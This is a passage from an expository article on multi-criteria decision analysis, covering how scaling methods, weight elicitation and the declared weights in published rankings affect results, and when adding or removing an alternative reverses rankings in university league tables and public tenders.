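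Max scaling has the advantage of keeping ratios. A flat with half the floor area of the largest gets 0.5, which is easy to explain. With min-max scaling, a score of 0.5 means halfway between the smallest and the largest flat on offer, and the smallest gets 0 however spacious it is. Tofallis objects that non-technical users can easily overlook this loss of proportion. The loss can mislead someone who reads the normalised scores, but it does not by itself harm a weighted-sum ranking, which depends only on differences between totals.

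The harm comes from dividing by a small range. Tofallis gives the example of schools whose class sizes run from 28 to 33. Min-max scaling gives the school with 28 pupils per class a score of 1 and the school with 33 a score of 0, as if the first were ideal and the second had no merit on this criterion. Suppose a parent gives class size a weight of 0.3 and exam pass rates, which run from 40% to 90%, a weight of 0.7. One pupil fewer per class is then worth 4.3 percentage points on the pass rate with min-max scaling, and 1.2 points with straight-line max scaling. The 4.3-point figure is probably far too high if the parent meant that class size in general matters somewhat less than exam results. It is exactly right if the parent had looked at the ranges and judged the difference of five pupils to be worth three-sevenths as much as the difference of 50 points.

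### Division by the total, vector scaling and z-scores

Three other scalings are common. Dividing by the total turns each score into a share of the column's sum. Vector scaling divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A z-score is the raw score minus the column's mean, divided by the column's standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. For cost criteria, the corresponding versions in Aytekin's catalogue are the reciprocal 1 ÷ x divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 1 minus the vector-scaled score, and the z-score with its sign reversed.

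Tofallis compares max scaling with division by the total using an example from a book by Pomerol and Barba-Romero. Candidate A scores 9 on the first criterion and 3 on the second, while candidate B scores 1 and 8. The weights are 2/5 and 3/5. A leads by 8 units on the first criterion and B by 5 on the second, so B wins if one unit of the second criterion is worth more than 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 units of the first.

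| Scaling | Divisors | Worth of one unit of criterion 2, in units of criterion 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 9 and 8 | 1.69 | B |
| Min-max | 8 and 5 | 2.40 | B |
| Division by the total | 10 and 11 | 1.36 | A |
| Vector | 9.06 and 8.54 | 1.59 | A |
| z-score | 4 and 2.5 | 2.40 | B |

Max scaling and division by the total disagree because they use different divisors. Both keep ratios, so, as Tofallis points out, a loss of proportion can't explain the disagreement. Min-max scaling works badly when there are only two alternatives, because it always gives 1 to the better alternative on each criterion and 0 to the other. With two criteria, the one with the larger weight then decides the outcome, whatever the raw scores. B would still win by 0.6 to 0.4 if A had scored 7.9 on the second criterion instead of 3.

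Division by the total and vector scaling rank the six candidates in the same order as max scaling. Division by the total is equivalent to max scaling with weights of about 27%, 18%, 21%, 17% and 18%, which are close to the stated ones. For z-scores, the equivalent weights are about 50%, 19%, 15%, 8% and 8%, similar to those for min-max scaling, which also puts E second. The methods should generally group this way when the columns differ in how tightly they are bunched, because the range and the standard deviation both measure spread, while the maximum and the total depend on the distance from zero.

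*Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (Cabral and Schachner, 2025) shows a similar pattern in a ranking of nine cryptocurrencies by criteria such as market capitalisation, volatility and trading volume. Division by the total and vector scaling gave identical rankings with a weighted sum. Min-max scaling swapped the top two, Bitcoin and Binance Coin, and two other adjacent pairs further down.

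Z-scores have caused difficulty in at least one published league table. The stated method of the *Complete University Guide 2013* was to rank British business schools by adding four z-scores with equal weights. When Tofallis applied this method, the London School of Economics came seventh, but the published table had it second. The compilers explained that they had reduced the weight of student satisfaction. Scores on its five-point scale ran only from 3.1 to 4.3, so small differences had large effects. The adjustment was reasonable, but readers couldn't have known about it.

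### Criteria where lower is better

Prices of 100, 125 and 200 show how the cost formulas differ:

| Price | min ÷ x | (max + min − x) ÷ max | 1 − x ÷ max | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 125 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two formulas always give the same scores at the lowest and highest costs but differ in between. Under min ÷ x, the first 25 of extra cost lowers the score by 0.2 and the next 75 lowers it by 0.3, so each unit of money counts twice as much in the first step as in the second. Under the straight-line form, every unit lowers the score by 0.005. If price and quality have equal weights and quality scores go up to 10, the bid at 125 needs a lead of 2 quality points to match the bid at 100 under min ÷ x, but only 1.25 under the straight-line form.

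In their example, Wang and Rangaiah used min ÷ x for the third criterion. Using the straight-line form instead raises the total of the last-placed alternative from 0.665 to 0.717 and leaves the alternative ranked just above it at 0.685, so the two swap places.

Mukhametzyanov (2025), in *Goal Inversion in Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, argues that thousands of studies are inaccurate because they use reciprocals, which distort the relative distances between raw scores. For the three prices, the first gap is 25% of the range and the second is 75%, but after min ÷ x they are 40% and 60%. Mukhametzyanov recommends replacing x with max + min − x, which reverses the order and preserves the gaps. Dividing the result by max gives the straight-line form in the table.

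One of the paper's examples has ten alternatives and seven criteria. The second alternative beats the first by 0.930 to 0.913 with min ÷ x, but loses by 0.931 to 0.969 with the straight-line form. Most of the change comes from one cost criterion with a weight of 0.368, on which the second alternative has a value of 0.04, the first has 0.05 and the worst has 0.20. On this criterion, the first alternative scores 0.8 with min ÷ x and 0.95 with the straight-line form. In another of the paper's examples, both formulas give the same weighted-sum order, and Mukhametzyanov concedes that the distortion is often modest.

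The case against reciprocals is weaker than the paper suggests. Preserving the gaps between raw scores is right only if value falls in a straight line as the raw score rises, and an additive value function may be curved. For example, three cars that use 5, 8 and 10 litres per 100 kilometres travel 20, 12.5 and 10 kilometres per litre. Applying min ÷ x to the litres per 100 kilometres gives 1, 0.625 and 0.5, and so does applying x ÷ max to the kilometres per litre. If a driver covers a fixed distance each year, the fuel bill is proportional to the litres per 100 kilometres, so the straight line fits. Someone who has a fixed amount of fuel and wants to travel as far as possible should use the reciprocal.

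Still, analysts seldom choose the curve for such a reason. Scikit-Criteria, the Python library that Cabral and Schachner used, has one ready-made step that replaces costs with reciprocals and another that reverses their sign. An analyst can easily pick one without thinking about what it implies for the person's preferences. Reciprocals also fail when a cost is zero, because min ÷ x then gives 0 to every alternative with a positive cost and is undefined for the free one.

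Analysts can often describe the same criterion as a cost or as a benefit, and with max scaling the description can change the scores. Suppose 1% of one supplier's parts are defective and 2% of another's. Scoring the defect rates by min ÷ x gives 1 and 0.5, but scoring the 99% and 98% of sound parts by x ÷ max gives 1 and 0.99. The straight-line form of max scaling has the same problem, because the maximum is 2 in one case and 99 in the other. Min-max scaling gives 1 and 0 either way. Pavličić (2000), in *Normalization of Attribute Values in MADM Violates the Conditions of Consistent Choice*, found that how the criteria are formulated can affect the final choice, and *Konzistentnost izbora metoda viseatributivne analize* gives examples for simple additive weighting.

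### When each scaling is defensible

A weight is the value of going from zero to the best score in the table under max scaling, and from the worst score to the best under min-max scaling. If value is roughly linear over the scores in question, the right scaling is the one whose range the person had in mind when setting the weights.

Dividing by the maximum is defensible when a criterion has a real zero, such as no floor area or no income, and the person setting the weight has considered the whole amount from zero up. It works poorly for ratings with an arbitrary zero and for profits that may be negative. It also works poorly for the GRE scores, because a weight of 30% would have to represent the value of going from 0 to 700, although no candidate scored below 590.

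Min-max scaling works for ratings and temperatures as well as for amounts with a real zero. It is defensible when the person setting the weights has seen the worst and best scores and judged how much the difference between them matters. It is hard to defend when the weights were set before the range of scores was known, for example in a general survey or in tender rules written before any bids arrived.

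Endpoints that don't depend on the alternatives avoid this last difficulty and keep the exchange rates fixed when an alternative is added or removed. A buyer could scale quality from the minimum acceptable standard to the best on the market, then set the weights for that range. Carrino's alternative index used endpoints from a survey of professors of economics and management in Venice. Compared with min-max scaling on the regional data, it put less emphasis on life expectancy and more on unemployment and early school leaving, and many regions changed rank.

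Some authors recommend trying several scalings. The European Commission's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), a set of training slides on composite indices, warns that different methods may give different rankings and suggests exploring the effect in a later sensitivity analysis. Mukhametzyanov can't single out a best method and recommends running five. Doing so shows whether the scaling matters, and for the six candidates it would confirm that F should come first. But Mukhametzyanov also constructed a table in which the five methods put five different alternatives first, so choosing the most frequent winner can't settle such a case. For second place among the six candidates, it would be better to ask the admissions committee whether an interview point is worth closer to 9 GRE points or 35.

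## What weights mean and how people set them

A committee can calculate its weights if it knows how many GRE points it would give up for one interview point. Many committees instead divide 100 points among the criteria according to how important each one seems. The two approaches can produce very different numbers because people use the word "weight" for three different things.

### Importance, swing and influence

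"Weight" can mean importance in general, as when a school says that safety matters more than price. It can also mean the value of moving from the worst score to the best on a criterion, a change that decision analysts call the criterion's swing. Under min-max scaling, the weights in the sum have this second meaning. People also use "weight" for a criterion's statistical influence, which is how much of the variation in the totals comes from differences on that criterion.

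Suppose a school is choosing among twelve minibuses. Six have a safety rating of 90 out of 100 and six have 92. Ten cost £40,000, one costs £30,000 and one costs £50,000. The cheapest and the most expensive are both rated 92. The head teacher thinks safety is far more important than price, and might give it 80% of the weight. But the head would rather save £20,000 than gain two rating points, so weights of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for safety may be about right for these buses.

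With those weights and min-max scaling, safety still accounts for 73% of the variance of the totals, because most of the buses cost the same. If six buses had cost £30,000 and six £50,000, with three of each safety rating at each price, price would have accounted for 69%, even though the head's opinion of safety and money would have been the same.

### Are importance weights a mistake?

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, accuse most makers of composite indices of mixing up importance and exchange rates. A composite index combines several statistics into one figure, usually to rank countries. Their argument runs as follows:

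1. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights fixes how much of one criterion makes up for the loss of a unit of the other.
2. The right ratio therefore depends on the units and the range of the scores.
3. Importance depends on neither. Someone who cares more about wildlife than about income does so however statisticians measure them.
4. Index makers nevertheless set weights by importance. A 2003 document from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends more weight for components "considered to be more significant".
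5. So the weights in most indices don't mean what their makers think they mean.

The first two premises follow from the algebra of scaling described earlier. Munda and Nardo's example is an index that weighs GDP against protected species. If its makers replace total GDP with GDP per head, they must change GDP's weight to keep the same trade-off, whereas a weight based on importance would not change.

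The third premise is more doubtful, since a person who calls safety twice as important as price may be thinking of typical differences in safety and price. Munda and Nardo base the fourth premise on the OECD document and don't count how many indices follow it.

They also conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance must replace the sum with a non-compensatory rule, under which a large lead on one criterion can't make up for a deficit on another. Their preferred rules start from a count that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the eighteenth century. It compares alternatives two at a time and gives each criterion's whole weight to whichever alternative is ahead on it. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo explain in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that the size of the lead makes no difference, so the scores need no common scale.

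This step holds only for people who insist on keeping importance weights. The analyst can also remove the inconsistency by keeping the sum and asking a better question to set the weights. Munda and Nardo accept that the trade-off method, which asks such a question, gives consistent weights, but they find it very complex and say that it can't work when scores are uncertain. The second objection is weak because the method uses imaginary alternatives whose scores the analyst states. Uncertainty about the real alternatives' scores makes their totals uncertain, whatever the weights.

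A Condorcet count would not help the head teacher either. With 80% of the weight on safety, a bus rated 92 for safety would beat one rated 90 even if the safer bus cost £20,000 more. Munda and Nardo have a better case for country indices, where there is no single decision maker to question and some of the scores are only grades.

### Swing weighting and the trade-off method

Both of the standard ways to set weights for a sum keep the ranges in view. Suppose a tenant is looking at flats with rents from €600 to €1,500 a month, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres and shops 100 to 500 metres away. (The ranges come from an experiment by Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*.) Swing weighting has four steps:

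1. The tenant imagines a flat with the worst level of everything: €1,500, 15 kilometres and 500 metres.
2. The tenant picks the one criterion to improve first, from its worst level to its best. Say this is rent, which gets 100 points.
3. The tenant rates the other improvements against it. Cutting the commute to 5 kilometres might be worth 60 points, and having shops 100 metres away 20.
4. The analyst divides each rating by the sum, 180. The weights are 0.56 for rent, 0.33 for the commute and 0.11 for shops.

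In the trade-off method, the tenant never rates anything and only says when two flats are equally good:

1. The analyst describes a flat with the highest rent and the shortest commute, and another with the longest commute and a lower rent. The shops are 500 metres away in both.
2. The tenant adjusts the lower rent until the two flats are equally attractive, say at €960.
3. The rent has then fallen by €540 out of a possible €900. If value is linear in rent, the commute's weight is 0.6 times that of rent.
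4. The analyst repeats the comparison for shops. If the tenant settles on €1,320, a fall of €180, the weight of shops is 0.2 times that of rent.
5. Since the weights must add up to 1, rent gets 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, and the others get 0.33 and 0.11.

An extra comparison can check the answers. These weights imply that having shops 100 metres away instead of 500 is worth as much as shortening the commute by a third of its range, or about 3.3 kilometres. If the tenant disagrees, at least one of the earlier answers needs rechecking.

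Swing weighting is quicker, but the tenant has to judge strength of preference by comparing the sizes of improvements. In the trade-off method, the tenant only has to say when they are indifferent between two options. However, if value does not change linearly with rent, the analyst has to know the shape of the curve before converting €960 into a score.

### Do people adjust weights when the range changes?

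If the rents on offer ran only from €1,050 to €1,500, the swing in rent would be half as large. If value is linear in rent, that swing would get 50 points instead of 100, and the weights would become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. Several experiments have tested whether people adjust their weights this way.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, recruited 24 psychology students, 20 of whom followed the instructions. The students used Edwards's SMART technique to weight six criteria for flats and six for the site of a liquefied gas plant, and the instructions told them to take ranges into account. The researchers then changed the range of one criterion in each problem, for example by lowering the highest number of break-ins per year from 20 to 15 for some students. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction and only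 one was correct. The required changes were typically below 20%, so random error could have hidden some real adjustment. The mistakes changed the best alternative in only 3 of the 40 cases.

A second experiment, with 69 students, used a more obvious change. Three cars did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and the experimenter considered mileage twice as important as how heavy the car was. The researchers told 34 of the students that someone had doubled every car's mileage, and that the mileage scores would still be 0, 50 and 100. The ratio of the two weights should then have risen from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 of these students said that nothing should change, and five gave the right answer. The other students read instructions saying that the weights should change, and 14 moved them the wrong way and 7 the right way. The researchers suspect that the wording was confusing.

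Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people judge importance against a range of plausible alternatives they already have in mind. This would explain why people can rank criteria before seeing any alternatives, and why a small change in the alternatives on offer doesn't affect their answers. As a remedy, they propose that analysts either drop the word "importance" and ask about steps from worst to best, or keep the word and define each scale over the plausible range.

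Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, introduced an index of how much people adjust their weights when a criterion's range changes. The index is 1 when people adjust their weights as much as theory requires and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. The study compared direct ratings of importance with a regression procedure, which infers weights statistically from people's overall judgements. Both methods showed too little adjustment, and direct ratings showed less than regression. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected the results of eight studies and gives index values of 0.17 to 0.75 for the 1993 study, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean.

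The way the analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. According to Monat's compilation, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for the trade-off method. The reply to Munda and Nardo is therefore largely right, since better questions remove most of the error, but people still adjust their weights too little when the ranges change.

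Monat's compilation also includes some evidence for the idea of plausible ranges. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of their six experiments. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, for which nobody could already have had a range in mind.

### Importance weights on fixed scales

Monat argues that an index of 0.62 may not be good enough. In one example, three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best on fuel economy, performance and style, but the buyer gives price 70% of the weight. Min-max scaling stretches the $200 difference over the whole scale, so the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0. Full adjustment would cut the weight of price to 18% and put the most expensive car first. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 51%, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

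Monat would instead let people keep their importance weights and change the scale. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000. On a scale from 0 to 10, the three prices then score 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, and the most expensive car wins easily.

To test this, Monat had 42 students and staff at an American university evaluate three similar cars both ways. With importance weights and fixed scales, all 42 sets of scores put the best-equipped car first and the cheapest last. With swing weights and min-max scaling, 41 put the same car first, but six put the cheapest above the middle one. Monat counts these six as errors, but some people may really have preferred the cheapest car, which cost $100 less than the middle one and was only one mile per gallon and one style point worse. Monat also designed the problem to expose the weakness of min-max scaling, and in a similar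 test with electric guitars the two methods hardly differed.

A weight on a fixed scale is still an exchange rate. It gives the value of going from the terrible price to the excellent one, so importance weights are correct only if people had those same endpoints in mind when they judged importance. Monat offers this as a hypothesis. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, but Monat objects that they never asked people where their scales began and ended. Until someone settles this, it is safer to fix the endpoints first and then ask people how much the swing between them matters.

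### How the questions shape the answers

Even when the ranges stay the same, people can give different weights if the method changes. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) tested this in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, an online experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each person listed three possible jobs and two to five criteria, then weighted the criteria by five methods. All five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of participants and gave the same complete order for 56%. Direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method produced similar weights, while SMART produced more unequal ones.

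The most unequal weights came from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria in pairs using phrases such as "strongly more important". The usual version turns these phrases into numbers from 1 to 9. When the researchers attached smaller numbers to most of the phrases, people kept choosing much the same ones, so the average ratio between the weights of the top two criteria fell from about 3.8 to about 2.3.

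Round numbers had a similar effect in the other methods. In swing weighting, 62% of the participants used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that such numbers may reflect little more than the order of the criteria. In SMARTER, an even simpler method, people only rank the criteria. When there are three, their weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. SMARTER's first choice matched that of each of the four rating and trade-off methods for 76% to 78% of the participants.

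When people used the trade-off method in the same experiment, 35 of 373 gave at least one answer which implied that a criterion had no value. Sun and colleagues also found inconsistencies in answers from 336 people in six European countries, who weighted the rent, commute and shops described above. The researchers compared the other criteria first with each person's most important criterion and then with the least important one. Someone with consistent preferences would get the same weights both times, but the middle criterion had an average weight of 0.27 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. For one person, the two figures differed by 0.66.

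Sun and colleagues blame anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. People adjust a level upwards from the worst one and stop too soon. The researchers recommend asking both sets of questions and combining the answers, which gave the middle criterion a weight of 0.30. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so a compromise between two biased figures may not be correct. But asking both ways reveals the disagreement, which the analyst can then discuss with the person.

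### Declared weights and actual influence

Weights can match people's exchange rates exactly and still not match each criterion's influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications, so a researcher might complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

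Paruolo and colleagues measure a criterion's influence in real indices by what they call its main effect, the share by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if that criterion could be held fixed. When the totals rise in a straight line with the criterion, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the two. The table shows the results for 400 universities in the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, as Saltelli and colleagues summarise them. The last column rescales the main effects to add up to about 100%.

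| Criterion | Declared weight | Main effect | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.82 | 36% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

Employers' opinions have more than twice the influence that their weight suggests, probably because employers and academics favour many of the same universities. The number of staff per student, the only criterion aimed at teaching, has less than half the influence that its weight suggests. In the Shanghai ranking, the influence of the criteria was somewhat closer to their declared weights.

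Two other indices had larger gaps between weights and main effects. In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment in education was weighted 11% and life expectancy 33%, but their main effects were 0.81 and 0.80. Countries that do well on one of the index's four criteria tend to do well on the others, so the weights hardly matter. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a "sustainable world", but their main effects were 0.64 and 0.06. Paruolo and colleagues attribute this gap to negative correlations between the index's components.

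These gaps show that readers shouldn't take a published weight as a share of influence, but not that the weights are wrong. Main effects depend on the squares of the weights, so doubling a weight quadruples the influence even when the criteria are uncorrelated and equally spread out. A criterion with no weight can have a large main effect if it is correlated with the others. Influence also depends on which alternatives are in the table, as in the minibus example, whereas an exchange rate need not depend on them.

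Influence would also be a poor target for setting weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would make each criterion's influence proportional to its declared importance. In four of the five indices they tried, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on that criterion.

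## When a third alternative changes the order of two others

Max scaling and min-max scaling take their endpoints from the scores in the table. Adding, removing or altering one alternative can therefore change the order of two others, even though their raw scores, the weights and the scaling formula stay the same. Decision analysts call this rank reversal.

### How one alternative shifts the exchange rate

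Suppose a tenant applies min-max scaling to the flats from the first section, P (8 for size and 3 for quiet), Q (5 and 9) and R (4 and 2), again with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. P's total is 0.66, Q's is 0.55 and R's is 0. The tenant then adds a fourth flat, S (1 and 2). P's total stays at 0.66 but Q's rises to 0.74, so Q moves into first place.

All the other flats dominate S, so the tenant would never choose it. It affects the other flats' totals only by lowering the smallest size score from 4 to 1. The range for size grows from 4 points to 7, so each point of size adds 0.086 to a total (0.6 ÷ 7) instead of 0.15 (0.6 ÷ 4). A point of quiet adds 0.057 in both cases. Adding S therefore reduces the value of one point of size from about 2.6 points of quiet to 1.5.

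P leads Q by 3 points of size and trails by 6 points of quiet, so P wins if a point of size is worth more than 2 points of quiet, and Q wins if it is worth less. More generally, suppose alternative X leads Y by a units on criterion 1 and Y leads X by b units on criterion 2. X has the higher total exactly when

(w₁ ÷ d₁) ÷ (w₂ ÷ d₂) > b ÷ a

The left-hand side is the exchange rate from the section on scaling, where d₁ and d₂ are the maxima or the ranges. A third alternative reverses the order when it moves this rate from one side of b ÷ a to the other. It can't do this if it changes d₁ and d₂ in the same proportion. It also can't put Y ahead of X if X dominates Y, because X then leads at every exchange rate.

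The scaling determines which new alternatives can change the order of the others. S would have had no effect under max scaling, since a dominated alternative never sets a new maximum. Under min-max scaling, a very poor alternative can set a new minimum. Division by the total is the most sensitive, because any new alternative with a positive score changes the total. In Pomerol and Barba-Romero's example from the section on scaling, this method put candidate A (9 and 3) ahead of candidate B (1 and 8), by 0.524 to 0.476. If another candidate with the same scores as A applies, B beats both by 0.364 to 0.318.

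### A shortlist that turns the order round

Tofallis takes an example from Pavličić in which a panel compares five candidates on four criteria. The panel weights the criteria equally, applies max scaling and adds the scaled scores. It then rejects candidates D and E, because D did very badly on criterion 1 and E on criterion 2, and repeats the calculation for the other three.

| Candidate | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total among five | Total on shortlist |
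|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 180 | 100 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 140 | 98 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 155 | 100 | 2.97 | 3.49 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 155 | 95 | 2.92 | – |
| E | 9 | 1 | 160 | 90 | 2.90 | – |

Removing D and E changes the order of the other three from A, B, C to C, B, A. Without E, the highest score on criterion 1 falls from 9 to 5, so C's 3-point lead over A on that criterion is worth 0.60 instead of 0.33. Without D, the highest score on criterion 2 falls from 9 to 8, so the value of A's 2-point lead there rises only from 0.22 to 0.25. A's lead of 0.14 on criterion 3 is unchanged. Overall, C goes from 0.03 behind A to 0.21 ahead.

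Removing only E, the last-placed candidate, is enough to reverse the order of the top three from A, B, C to C, B, A. If the panel removes only D, the order is still A, B, C.

Min-max scaling would have ranked the three in the order A, C, B before and after the rejections. It isn't safer in general, though, as the example of the flats shows. Tofallis notes that the same problem can arise when dividing by the total or using z-scores.

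One point on criterion 1 is worth one point on criterion 2 in the full table, but 1.6 points on the shortlist. Rejecting two candidates gives the panel no reason to change this trade-off.

### The Shanghai ranking

Shortlists are usually private, but the *Academic Ranking of World Universities*, better known as the Shanghai ranking, applies max scaling in public every year. It has six criteria:

- alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals
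- staff with these prizes
- highly cited researchers
- articles in *Nature* and *Science*
- all articles in two large citation indexes
- performance per member of staff

The best university on each criterion gets 100. In the 2008 edition, alumni and performance per member of staff each had a weight of 10%, and the other four criteria had 20% each.

*Should you believe in the Shanghai ranking?* (Billaut, Bouyssou and Vincke, 2009) uses an invented example with two equally weighted criteria to show how a third alternative can change the order of two others. University h, which stands for Harvard, leads on both criteria. In the last column, h's score on criterion 2 has risen from 500 to 700 and everything else is the same.

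| University | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total when h has 500 | Total when h has 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2,000 | 500 or 700 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| a | 160 | 435 | 47.5 | 35.1 |
| b | 400 | 370 | 47.0 | 36.4 |
| c | 640 | 305 | 46.5 | 37.8 |
| d | 880 | 240 | 46.0 | 39.1 |
| e | 1,120 | 175 | 45.5 | 40.5 |
| f | 1,360 | 110 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| g | 1,600 | 45 | 44.5 | 43.2 |

The order of the seven universities below h reverses completely. From a to g, each university has 240 units more than the one before on criterion 1 and 65 units less on criterion 2. The 240 units add 6 points to the total. The 65 units subtract 6.5 points when the maximum on criterion 2 is 500, but only 4.6 points when it is 700. Any maximum above about 542 would have reversed the order. To keep the original exchange rate between the criteria, the compilers would have had to raise the weight of criterion 2 in proportion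 to its maximum, from 0.50 to about 0.58 after rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

Billaut and colleagues point out a perverse incentive. A university that is weak on a criterion benefits when the leader on that criterion pulls further ahead, because differences between the other universities on it then count for less. University g rose six places this way, with no new publications of its own.

They admit that they chose the numbers carefully. All seven universities flip at once because they are evenly spaced along a straight line, and a real table with six criteria would not produce such a neat result. The ranking's compilers didn't publish their raw data and made undisclosed adjustments to some scores, so outsiders couldn't count the reversals in past editions.

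The scores published in 2026 show that the method still has this weakness. On ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* page, the best university on each criterion still scores 100, and the weights from 2008 reproduce the totals of leading universities to within rounding. The compilers also rescale the totals so that the overall winner gets 100, which doesn't affect the order.

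A small change in one university's output would have reversed the order of two others in the 2026 ranking. Tsinghua University is 18th with a total of 48.3, and the highest-placed Swiss university is 19th with 48.0. On the criterion for all articles, Tsinghua has 87.6 and the Swiss university has 49.1. Zhejiang University has the maximum of 100 but is 24th overall, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *14 Shanghai universities rank among world's top 1,000* (2026). If Zhejiang had published 5% more articles, Tsinghua's score would have fallen to 83.4 and the Swiss university's to 46.8. Before the final rescaling, Tsinghua would have lost 0.83 points and the Swiss university 0.47, which is enough to overturn Tsinghua's lead of 0.25. Zhejiang would still have been behind both. The scores for performance per member of staff would also have shifted slightly in the Swiss university's favour.

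A difference of one place in a ranking matters little to most readers, but some governments set targets by rank. Billaut and colleagues quote a 2007 letter in which the French president asked the minister for higher education to get two French institutions into the world's top 20 and ten into the top 100. A third university's output could decide whether a country meets such a target when one of its institutions is near the cut-off.

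### Tenders scored by lowest price over price

In public procurement, a supplier can lose a contract because of a reversal. Many buyers score price with the min ÷ x formula, which divides the lowest price by the bid's own price, so the cheapest bid gets full marks. Procurement researchers call such a formula relative because a bid's score depends on the other bids, whereas an absolute formula uses only the bid itself.

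Suppose a buyer awards up to 50 points for price in this way and up to 50 for quality, at half a point for each quality mark out of 100.

| Bid | Price | Quality mark | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100,000 | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| B | €125,000 | 88 | 84 | 72 |
| C | €70,000 | 30 | – | 65 |

C comes last, but its bid changes the winner from A to B. Without C, A wins because it leads B by 10 points on price and trails by only 9 on quality. With C, A's and B's price scores both fall by 30%, which reduces A's price lead to 7 points. Any losing bid below €90,000 would have the same effect.

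Some buyers use a straight-line formula, in which the price score is the maximum points times (2 − price ÷ lowest price). A very cheap new bid then has the opposite effect. It reduces the lowest price, so each euro of difference counts for more and the cheaper of two other bids gains. The same extra bid could therefore have opposite effects for two buyers who use the same weights but different formulas.

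Many buyers defend relative formulas by saying that reversals are rare. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, tested this on 303 Dutch tenders, 252 of them from a buying office that mainly serves six ministries. For 211 tenders with a relative price formula, they calculated whether a fictional bid could have changed the winner without winning itself. This was possible in 28 tenders (13%). In another 75, the winner had both the lowest price and the best quality, so no such bid could have changed the winner.

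Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, took 382 tenders from the database of Negometrix, a procurement company that Siderius runs. They collected 38 scoring formulas, 24 of them relative. To test for reversals, they applied 22 of the relative formulas to the 315 tenders with at least three bids, removed one bid and ranked the rest again. The table compares the main results of the two studies.

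| Study | Change to the tender | Tenders or formula | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schotanus and colleagues | Fictional losing bid added | 100 tenders with no minimum quality | 19.0% |
| Schotanus and colleagues | Fictional losing bid added | 111 tenders with a minimum quality | 8.1% |
| Schotanus and colleagues | Cheapest bid removed | Real tenders | 2.4% |
| Stilger and colleagues | Winning bid removed | Lowest price ÷ price | 1.9% |
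| Stilger and colleagues | Losing bid removed | Lowest price ÷ price | 0.07% |

The 19% figure measures how often a reversal was possible, not how often one would occur. The researchers chose the fictional prices to produce reversals, and these averaged 42% below the cheapest real bid. In 60% of the tenders they analysed, the second-cheapest real bid was at most 20% above the cheapest, so bids as low as the fictional ones must be fairly unusual.

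The figures for removals involve only real bids, and the two studies roughly agree that the order reverses in about one tender in 40 or 50 when the score is the lowest price divided by the bid's price. Another formula that Stilger and colleagues tested produced a reversal in 10% of tenders after the winner was removed, and one produced none.

Schotanus and colleagues also simulated when removing a bid matters most. Without a minimum quality, the reversal rate came close to 4% when price had 50% to 70% of the weight, and fell towards zero when price had almost all the weight or almost none. The rate averaged 2.1% with three bids and 4.8% with eight. Reversals nearly disappeared when prices varied by only about 5%.

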